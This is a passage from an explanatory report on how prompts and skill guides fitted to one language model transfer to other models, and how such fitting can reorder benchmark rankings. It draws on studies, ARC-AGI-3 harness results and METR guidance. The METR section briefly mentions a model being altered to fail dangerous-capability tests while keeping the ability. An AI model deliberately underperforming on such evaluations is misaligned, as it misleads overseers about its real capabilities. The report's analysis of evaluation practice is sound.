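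The ability of the model that writes the skill also matters. GPT-5.4-mini scored 43.2 on spreadsheets with a skill it wrote from its own runs, and 45.5 with the skill that the stronger GPT-5.5 had apparently written from GPT-5.4's runs. But GPT-5.4-nano did worse with the transferred skill, scoring 26.5, compared with 35.4 with the skill it wrote itself.

The spreadsheet skills in *SkillOpt* include rules such as inspecting a workbook's structure before editing it. Another rule is to write calculated values into the cells, even when the task mentions a formula, because the scoring program reads values. A spreadsheet skill developed for GPT-5.5 in Codex raised that model's score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly more than a skill developed in Claude Code did. The rule about values follows from how the benchmark is scored, so it should work for any model in any harness, but it would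 produce the wrong result for a person who wanted a live formula.

A mathematics skill moved from Codex to Claude Code raised the score only from 40.8% to 42.4%, compared with 56.5% for a skill developed in Claude Code. The mathematics skills also include a rule about the task, which is to prefer the strongest justified statement among the answer options, so facts about the task don't guarantee that a skill will transfer.

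Instructions that correct a model's habits are harder to make portable. One approach is to name a result that the model can check. "Do not stop after describing a plan" assumes a particular habit. "Before finishing, reopen the saved file and check that every requested cell is filled" could help any model that leaves work undone, and would add only a few steps for a careful model. Nobody appears to have compared the two wordings, and the excessive checking that Dong and colleagues found shows that such a line can lead to more checking than intended.

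### Partial transfer to other providers

Most of the gain can disappear when a prompt moves to another provider's model, even if the prompt still helps on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses GRACE, an optimization method that revises a prompt using three right and three wrong answers at a time. It keeps a revision only if the revision scores higher on validation questions. After five rejections in a row, it compresses the prompt by merging repeated points and replacing details of particular cases with general advice.

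The researchers optimized prompts for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and then ran them on models from two other providers. The average gain was 16.7 points on DeepSeek-V3, 7.2 on Llama 3.3 70B and 5.9 on GPT-4.1. They also optimized prompts directly on GPT-4.1, so readers can calculate how much of that gain the DeepSeek-V3 prompts achieved.

| Task | GPT-4.1, initial prompt | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3's prompt | GPT-4.1, own prompt | Retained share |
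|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 | 0.17 |
| Translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 0.65 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 0 |
| Movie recommendation | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 | −0.47 |
| **Average** | **74.3** | **80.2** | **93.8** | **0.30** |

The transferred prompt for reasoning about beliefs lowered GPT-4.1's score by 4.5 points, or 18 of 400 questions. Geometric shapes account for more than 60% of the total shortfall. DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.0 on that task with the same prompt, so something in the prompt worked for one model and not for the other.

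The true retained share may be slightly higher than 0.30. Shi and colleagues reported the best test result among several finalist prompts, which could inflate the score of the prompt that GPT-4.1 had helped to choose.

GRACE's prompts transferred better than those from PromptAgent, an optimizer without the compression step. PromptAgent's prompts from DeepSeek-V3 added only 2.1 points for Llama and 2.4 for GPT-4.1. Removing case-specific details may have helped, but the two methods differ in other ways, and GRACE's prompts were also better on DeepSeek-V3 itself.

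### Shortening a prompt too far

Shortening a prompt can also make it less portable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* used a program to shorten prompts, starting from a 1,749-character worked example of turning programming instructions into logical formulas. The program removed one piece at a time, keeping each removal if the model's output stayed the same, until it could remove nothing more. The table shows how well five of the resulting prompts worked on the other models.

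| Model used for shortening | Temperature | Tokens left | Other models that gave valid output | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 29 | 4 of 5 | under 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 0 | 63 | 0 of 5 | – |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 0 | 90 | 5 of 5 | 96.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 0.5 | 97 | 5 of 5 | 93.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 153 | 5 of 5 | 88.8% |

At temperature 0, Qwen-2.5-32b's 63-token version worked perfectly in all ten runs on that model but on none of the others. When the researchers repeated the process at temperature 0.5, it stopped at 97 tokens, and that version worked on all five models.

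Still, 22 of the 30 pairings of a shortened prompt with another model gave valid output at temperature 0, and 28 did at temperature 0.5. Length can't fully explain which prompts carried over, because a 29-token prompt worked on more models than the 63-token one. The study tested only two pairs of instructions, on older models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

These results fit with GRACE's if the effect of compression depends on what it removes. In one run, GRACE replaced detailed clauses about conditionals and speakers with a single general sentence that still covered the same cases, and the score stayed at 94.6%. Shortening a guide until it only just works for one model may delete information that nothing replaces, and testing on that model alone won't reveal the loss.

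### Why readability is not enough

A prompt can transfer even when people can't understand it. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary requests and had the small open model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each. For each request, they searched token by token for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. The result for "Name two ways to aerate soil" was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

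The researchers gave these prompts to other models and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response answered the original request. Of the 100 prompts, 75 got the top rating on Google's Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. On Vicuna-7B, the model the prompts were optimized on, 71 got it, so Gemini Pro handled the garbled text at least as well.

Some of this success may come from readable words that survived the search, such as "aerate soil", since the search started from GPT-4's guess at the original request. But the strange tokens matter too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens at random, the garbled prompts lost more of their effectiveness than the original requests did.

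Most improvement guides are much longer than these prompts and ask for more than an answer to a simple question. Still, the experiment shows that a prompt can work on another provider's model for reasons a human reader can't see. A guide in plain English can also fail, as Qwen's repository files did when Nemotron received them in the probe-and-refine study. A person therefore can't tell much about whether a guide will carry over from how clear and sensible it seems. Readability does help a person spot a false statement or a leaked answer.

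### Learning from several models

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills transfer better when they come from several models' runs. Its benchmark has 382 workplace tasks, such as extracting transactions from bank statements and fixing database queries. In a test of transfer between models, skills from the combined runs of several models led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model's runs, depending on the model.

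Belikova and colleagues say they used the same number of runs to develop each skill, so extra data shouldn't explain the lead of at least 13.7 points. In their other experiments, "narrow" skills come from one task and "diverse" skills from five. The diverse skills did better there too, but they also drew on more material, so the gain can't be credited to diversity alone. For example, when Claude Code revised a presentation skill, the average share of tests passed was 56.8% after one task and 87.5% after five, measured on only three held-out tasks.

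The more serious uncertainty is whether the target models were among the sources. The combined runs came from "all models", and the paper doesn't name the models used in the transfer test. Some of them probably contributed runs to the skill they were tested with. GPT-4.1's shortfall of 13.6 points with DeepSeek-V3's prompts shows that a loss of this size can occur when prompts aren't based on a model's own failures. But each target would have supplied only a fraction of the combined runs. A leave-one-model-out comparison would show how much of the lead remains for unseen models.

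Weaker source models gave better skills than stronger ones in this experiment. Ni and colleagues found the opposite, but their source models also wrote the skills, whereas Belikova and colleagues used separate models for rewriting. Both results make sense if weak models' failures reveal more of what can go wrong and strong models are better at turning failures into advice. The most portable prompt in the chess study also came from a weak model, but this isn't a reliable rule, because the skill file from Qwen3.5-9B's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score.

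Drawing on many models doesn't help if the tasks are too similar. When Belikova and colleagues developed and tested a skill for working with PDFs on project managers' tasks, it gained 11.7 points. A version developed and tested on data scientists' tasks gained 6.2. Using either version for the other job lowered the score by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A project manager needs a summary of a PDF and a data scientist needs the data in it, so advice written for one job can be wrong for the other.

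### Keeping advice for shared failures

A team can use several models' failures to decide which advice belongs in a general guide:

1. Run models from at least three providers on the development items several times, and keep the failures that recur.
2. Remove the models' names and sort all the failures into one list of types.
3. Count how many providers' models show each type, and write advice only for types that appear in at least two.
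4. Order the advice by the average failure rate across models. Ordering it by the total number of failures would let the weakest model dominate.

The team should count shared types of failure rather than shared tasks, because two models can make the same mistake on different tasks. It also shouldn't require every model to show a failure. The meeting-assistant experiments had few questions that all five models got wrong, so that requirement could discard most of the useful advice.

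In the spreadsheet example, this rule would remove the advice about early stops, so the team would give up 3 real points for its source model and nothing for the second. The rule also requires more runs, since five attempts by three models on 100 items take 1,500 runs, instead of 500 for one model.

Ni and colleagues have their merging model favor changes that recur across runs. But all the runs come from one model, so changes that reflect only that model's tendencies can also recur and be kept. Merging proposals from several providers' models, and recording which model each came from, would let the same step filter out such changes.

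### Testing each clause on another provider's model

Even when two models share a failure, the same advice may not fix it in both. A team can test this by adding a model from a second provider to the loop that accepts or rejects changes to the guide. In *SkillOpt*, the loop accepts an edit only if the target model's score rises on a separate set of selection items. A stricter loop would require both models' scores to rise.

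Small effects make such a rule unreliable. Suppose a clause changes the outcome of 10 tasks in 100, fixing six and breaking four, so its true effect is 2 points. The measured change has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{0.10/100} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. The clause then has about a 74% chance of raising one model's score, and a 54% chance of raising both if it is equally good for them. A clause with no average effect would pass with one model half the time and with both a quarter of the time, ignoring ties. The second model therefore halves the number of useless clauses that get through, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the useful ones that the first model would have accepted. Using more development items, or testing a few related clauses together, makes both kinds of mistake less common.

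The strict rule would reject the line about early stops, which adds 3 points for the source model and nothing for the other. A looser rule could accept any line that helps one model and doesn't clearly harm the other. This would keep the 3-point gain, but the guide would still fit the source model better.

Each change now needs twice as many runs, and the final test needs a model from a third provider because the second provider's model is no longer held out.

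### Removing clauses one at a time

A team can find which clauses in its guide depend on the source model by running the full guide on several models, removing one clause, and running them all again on the same development items. If every model's score falls, the clause is worth keeping in the general guide. If only the source model's score falls, the clause probably corrects a tendency of that model, and the team can delete it or move it to a separate section for that model. The team should also delete any clause whose removal raises scores.

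Testing a 12-clause guide this way on three models, with 100 items each, takes 13 versions and 3,900 runs per pass, or 19,500 runs for five passes to reduce noise. Testing whole sections first and splitting only those that seem to matter would take fewer runs.

Clauses can also depend on one another. Ni and colleagues found that the value of a change to a skill file often depended on which other changes accompanied it, and that picking the best changes individually was less reliable than merging them all. An instruction to recalculate formulas, for instance, may look useless until another clause gets the model to save the file. So after the deletions, the team has to test the shortened guide as a whole.

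Every deletion should be tested on more than one model, because removing text that only the source model can do without causes the same problem as Qwen-2.5-32b's 63-token prompt. Deleting clauses specific to the source model also removes any gain they gave that model.

### A version for each target

A team can also adapt the guide to each model instead of using one text for all of them, so the source model keeps its full gain. The simplest way is to write a new guide based on the target model's failures, which can be cheap for short prompts. Optimizing a prompt for classifying questions cost about $2.80 with GRACE and $10.50 with PromptAgent. Skills for agents cost more. In *SkillOpt*, producing one skill for GPT-5.5 took between 21 million and 214 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

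Belikova and colleagues propose leaving the shared skill unchanged and adding a short introduction for each model, distilled from that model's runs. They haven't tested this, but it would separate facts about the task from corrections of each model's habits.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, describe a way to adapt a prompt without optimizing it again for every new task. It works like this:

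1. Choose a small set of calibration tasks, in this case programming problems.
2. For each task, optimize one prompt for the source model and another for the target model.
3. Have a strong model (GPT-5 in these experiments) compare the pairs of prompts and summarize how those for the target differ from those for the source.
4. For a new task, give GPT-5 this summary and the source model's prompt, and ask it to rewrite the prompt for the target.

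The researchers tested this on five programming benchmarks with prompts from GPT-4o. The table shows average scores calculated from their results. The third column is for OpenAI's GPT-5 prompt optimizer, which rewrites a prompt without the summary, and the last is for prompts optimized directly for the target model.

| Target | GPT-4o's prompt | GPT-5 optimizer | PromptBridge | Optimized for the target |
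|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 | – |

The adapted prompts did about as well as prompts optimized for the target, and they beat GPT-4o's prompt by 5 to 6 points on all three models. The summary was important. When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5 five of the prompt pairs instead of the summary, o3 averaged 65.0 and Llama averaged 36.2.

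These figures may overstate how well the method repairs a poor fit between models. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o's prompt "can also be viewed as a default prompt", so it may not have been tailored to GPT-4o. Some of the 5 to 6 points could come from replacing an ordinary prompt with a better one that might have helped GPT-4o too.

Their experiment on SWE-bench Verified avoids this problem because they first optimized the prompt on its source model, o4-mini, which raised that model's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. Adapting this prompt, rather than using it unchanged, improved the score by 27.39% for o3, 15.79% for Llama and 2.5% for GPT-4o. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the improvement for o3 was 39.44%. These are relative gains, not percentage points. On one of the five programming benchmarks, for example, o3's score rose by 7.75 points, from 48.61 to 56.36, which is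 a relative gain of 15.9%.

Results were less consistent when several agents worked together. In a four-agent system, adapting the planning agent's prompt lowered the score from 92.07 to 87.20 when only that agent switched from GPT-4o to Llama. When all four agents switched to Llama, adapting the prompts barely changed the score, from 87.59 to 87.80. On travel planning, a summary learned only from programming tasks raised o3's pass rate from 0.56% to 2.22%, apparently from one successful plan to four out of 180.

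Calibration is the most demanding part of PromptBridge, since a team has to optimize prompts for both models on every calibration task. The team can reuse each model's calibrated prompts but needs a new summary for every ordered pair of models, so moving prompts in either direction among five models would take 20 summaries. After calibration, the target no longer counts as an unseen model, even on new tasks.

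## How a fitted guide changes comparisons between models

When a team tests several models with a guide fitted to one of them, only that model gets the extra gain from the fit. If the gain is larger than another model's lead over the fitted model, it can reverse the ranking of the two.

In this invented example, a team puts equal effort into writing two guides, one based on model A's failures and the other on model B's. It then tests both guides on both models with the same unseen tasks and scores each pairing by the percentage of tasks solved.

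| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 50 | 54 | B by 4 |
| Both use the guide from A's failures | 62 | 58 | A by 4 |
| Both use the guide from B's failures | 56 | 65 | B by 9 |
| Each uses the guide from its own failures | 62 | 65 | B by 3 |

B outscores A when neither model has a guide and when each has its own. But a team that wrote only A's guide and gave it to both models would report that A beats B by 62 to 58. Both scores would be correct, and the models would have had the same guide, tasks and harness.

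The additive model gives the size of the distortion. Let $L$ be A's lead over B with a guide that draws on neither model's failures, and $c$ the own-model advantage. A's lead is then $L + c$ with its own guide and $L - c$ with B's guide, so

$$L = \frac{4 + (-9)}{2} = -2.5, \qquad c = \frac{4 - (-9)}{2} = 6.5.$$

With a guide that favors neither model, B would lead by 2.5 points. A's guide moves the result 6.5 points in A's favor, which puts A ahead. The same guide would not have changed the order if B had led by 10.

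Shepard and Albrecht observed this kind of reversal in their probe-and-refine study. Without guidance, Nemotron scored 3 points higher than Qwen, but when both used the files tuned on Qwen, it scored 20 points lower. When each model had its own files, Nemotron was only 6 points behind, though it didn't regain the lead as B did in the invented example.

A fitted prompt can also distort the size of a lead without reversing it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on following directions, LLaMA-3.1-8B beat DeepSeek-1.5B by 3 points when each used its own prompt, by 2 when both used DeepSeek-1.5B's prompt, and by 28 when both used Qwen2.5-32B's.

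### Four policies for comparing models

An evaluator can give the models no guide, give them all the same guide, develop a separate guide for each with equal effort, or give each a leave-one-model-out guide, which is developed from the other models' failures. With only two models, A and B, each gets the guide developed from the other's failures. The table shows each policy applied to the invented example.

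| Policy | Result in the example | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | B by 4 | How well the models do with a plain prompt |
| One shared guide | A by 4 or B by 9, depending on the source | How well the models do with that particular text |
| Equal effort on a guide for each model | B by 3 | How well each model does after a fixed amount of tailoring |
| A leave-one-model-out guide for each model | B by 2 | How well each model does with advice drawn from other models |

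Leaving out the guide takes the least work, is the easiest policy for outsiders to repeat, and removes advice that could favor some models. But the wording of a plain prompt may still suit some models better than others, and it can change. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, gives all models the same system prompt. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new version that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward from one turn to the next. ARC Prize didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from different prompts, and the new prompt includes a small piece of advice.

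A shared guide gives every model the same text, and it suits a company that wants one set of instructions for whichever model it runs. But it can distort the comparison, as in the example. The team can avoid this by basing the guide on failures from models outside the comparison. If that's impossible, the team can use the same number of failures from each model being compared to spread the advantage. Some models may still benefit more than others from having their failures included.

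The case for tailoring a guide to each model is that customers do the same. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) distinguish "model-centric" evaluation, in which every model gets the same prompt, from "application-centric" evaluation, in which the prompt can also be improved. They argue that anyone choosing a model for an application should first optimize the prompt for each candidate.

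Equal effort is hard to achieve. Even if the team gives every model the same optimizer and budget, the optimizer may work better for some models than others. In one of Sadjoli and colleagues' experiments, the optimizer produced no new prompt for one of the models, and Shepard and Albrecht's tuning largely stalled on Nemotron. A comparison made this way therefore partly measures how well the tailoring method suits each model.

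Leave-one-model-out guides treat the models alike, since no model gets a guide based on its own failures. They are suited to testing which model would do best with advice that already exists. Their weakness is that each model gets a different guide. In the example, A gets the guide based on B's failures, which is slightly better in general, so B leads by 2 points instead of 2.5. This matters less in a larger pool, where the guides overlap more. Few customers need this comparison, however, because a company that has a model's failures has no reason to ignore them.

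The choice depends on which claim the team wants to make. A team that has already published a comparison with a shared guide can at least check whether the guide determined which model led. To do this, the team writes a second guide from B's failures, with the same effort, and runs both models again. If the same model leads with both guides, the own-model advantage didn't determine the order. In the invented example, the same model would not lead with both guides.

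### How easily rankings change

Sadjoli and colleagues compared five anonymous models from 2024, three closed and two open, on three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. They scored each model with a standard prompt, then with instructions optimized for that model, using GPT-4o to suggest improvements.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average across the eight datasets was 0.23. Five models form ten pairs, so on average roughly six pairs kept their order and four swapped. The value ranged from −0.40, on questions about company products, to 0.95, on sorting requests to a digital assistant, where optimization had little effect on any model. When they also optimized worked examples, which they did only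 on the public datasets, the average was 0.36.

Some of this reordering is probably noise. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization once, so they can't say how much results vary between runs, and models with nearly equal scores swap places easily. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, ahead of the three closed models and one with 123 billion parameters. The results show that rankings depend on the prompts. But the researchers did not test whether a prompt optimized for one model helps another, so their results don't show how the models would rank if they all got a prompt fitted to one of them.

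Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They started from the standard prompts of HELM, a benchmarking framework from Stanford, and tried four alternatives. One reformatted the same instruction, one also asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), and two used optimizers that added worked examples or new instructions. When they gave each model whichever prompt worked best for it, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows the three changes they highlight, with an added column for chain of thought.

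| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Chain of thought for both | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 76.2 / 79.7 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 83.1 / 90.7 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.2 / 35.3 | 34.7 / 35.3 |

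All three swaps occur when both models get the same generic request to reason step by step, without any fitting to a model. On medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 14 points from the request and o3 Mini almost none, which erased o3 Mini's 13-point lead. o3 Mini had little to gain because it reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Claude's gain is much larger than the margin of about 3 points on each score. The result is also a problem for the no-guide policy, because HELM's plain prompt had put Claude at a disadvantage.

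Optimization added little beyond chain of thought. Averaged over models and benchmarks, scores were 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the optimizers. On MMLU-Pro, replacing chain of thought with each model's best prompt reordered only the bottom three models, which were within three points of one another both times. Aali and colleagues kept the test items away from the optimizers, but they picked each model's best prompt by its test score. This slightly inflates every model's score, which can be enough to reorder models this close.

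A third study, *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026), shows how far a ranking can move when someone chooses prompts to favor one model. It covers six embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar texts. These models also take a short instruction describing the task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 sensible instructions, averaging eight words, for each of 11 datasets, and ran all six embedding models with every instruction.

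Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that any of six models could rank first if it got its best instruction for each dataset and the others got their worst. This included bge-small, which ranked last with the default instructions. They present this as an upper limit, since it requires one party to choose every model's prompts. This happens when, for example, a company runs its rivals' models for its own announcement, though few would deliberately pick the worst prompts. In a milder test, where one model got its best instructions and the others kept the defaults, bge-large rose from fifth place to third. A developer could cause such a change without trying to cheat, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

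These instructions are much shorter than an improvement guide, and embedding models don't carry out multi-step tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to such guides. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also chose the best instructions by their scores on the same datasets they used for the ranking, so part of the changes in rank will be due to luck.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

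The adaptation concerns the model's memory. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, through which the model can carry forward notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that the provider designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue. Neither feature gives the model advice about the games, so the 30-point gap isn't evidence about prompt wording.

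The adapted setup did start the way an improvement guide does, with somebody reading one model's failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the two models' recorded reasoning with a correct strategy for each game to find where they went wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits that analysis with prompting a closer look at the failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8%.

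OpenAI's researchers noticed that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of its previous length. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings. It says that its products use both and that its models are trained to work this way.

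The Decoder reported that OpenAI then claimed Sol had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.16% in an official test. ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the main dispute is whether the official harness used an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude. If so, the shared harness suited Claude better than Sol. But OpenAI's result doesn't show which model is better either, because OpenAI adapted the setup only for Sol. Sol's 38.3% also comes from the public games, while official scores come from a separate set.

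ARC Prize now tests with both harnesses. The next table shows some of its results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
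| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapted one. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness measures how models compare with the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the context features its provider built for it. Of the four policies, the standard harness is close to having no guide, and the adapted one resembles a guide for each model, except that it changes settings instead of advice.

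Mixing scores from standard and adapted harnesses leads to false comparisons. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, but GPT-5.6's score comes from the standard harness and GPT-6's from the adapted one. GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over GPT-5.6.

The choice of harness may even decide which company's model leads. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, about 9 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. The Results page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. Fable 5.2's higher score probably also comes from an adapted harness. If so, Anthropic's model leads when both use the standard harness, but OpenAI's leads when each provider uses its own. OpenAI's lead is only about 2 points, however, and ARC Prize reports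 single runs, not averages.

### When fitting a model is the aim

People who fit prompts to a model can defend this by arguing that if a company will always run the model with those prompts, a score without them measures a system that nobody uses. OpenAI makes a similar argument about settings, recommending that people compare its models using evaluations that match real use in its products.

Another reason to fit a prompt closely to a model is to find out how much the model can do. In its 2024 guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asks for a score that represents what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. A test with a plain prompt could miss a dangerous ability that a user, or someone who had stolen the model, would bring out with better prompts and tools. The developer might also have altered the model so that it fails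 the test while keeping the ability.

The METR procedure starts like the writing of an improvement guide, with the model's failures on development tasks. Evaluators sort them into three kinds:

- Spurious failures are easy to fix, and the same fix works for nearly all tasks. One example is a model that describes what completing the task would involve and then doesn't do it.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to reduce these on the development tasks.
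- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps here but may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

On the test tasks, evaluators may still repair spurious failures, or even count those runs as successes, but they have to leave real failures as they are. They can decide in advance whether to treat tradeoffs as spurious or real failures.

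In the spreadsheet example, the line telling the model not to stop after making a plan would count as a fix for a spurious failure. METR would want it in the prompt even if no other model needed it, because the aim is to measure what this one model can do. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign that the prompt fits the tasks too closely. Evaluators who see this gap should ideally also test a version with less fitting. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

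Both objections are sound, and only some of the conclusions people draw from the score are wrong. In the invented example, A's 62 points show how well A can do with its guide, but they don't show that A is better than B, which scored 58 with advice written for another model.

The same applies to tests for dangerous abilities. If evaluators spend a month on A and an afternoon on B, a low score for B may only mean that they haven't yet found what B can do. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Anyone calling B the safer model would need to be able to declare this about B too.

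### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge which claim a score supports only if they know how the team developed the guide. Four facts matter most.

| What to disclose | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The source models, and any model that wrote or edited the guide | Which models in the comparison the guide may favor |
| The number of drafts, and how the team chose between them | How much of the winning score could be luck |
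| The items that people or programs saw before the guide was final | Whether the score comes from unseen tasks |
| The effort spent on each model, in drafts, runs, hours or money | Whether a rival's lower score may reflect less tailoring |

A team that compares models with a shared guide could explain in a few sentences how it fitted the guide: "We based the guide on 48 failures by model A on 100 development items. We wrote six drafts and kept the one that gave A its highest score on those items. We did not run model B until the guide was final. All scores are from 200 other items." Readers would then know that the tasks were unseen, that choosing among six drafts could not have inflated the final scores, and that the comparison favors A.

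Reports should also give each model's score without the guide, publish the guide's full text and name the harness, as ARC Prize does in its GPT-6 Astra report. If the team tested several guides, the range of scores is more informative than the best score. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend that benchmarks in general report results over many prompts instead of a single figure.

Published studies usually disclose some of the effort spent on each model. Sadjoli and colleagues give the number of optimization steps and training examples, which were the same for every model, but had to withhold the models' names for confidentiality. Aali and colleagues name their models and report 16 trials for one optimizer and 13 for the other. Company announcements often take rivals' scores from other publications, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that case the company made no effort of its own on the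 rival models, and the report should state this next to the scores.
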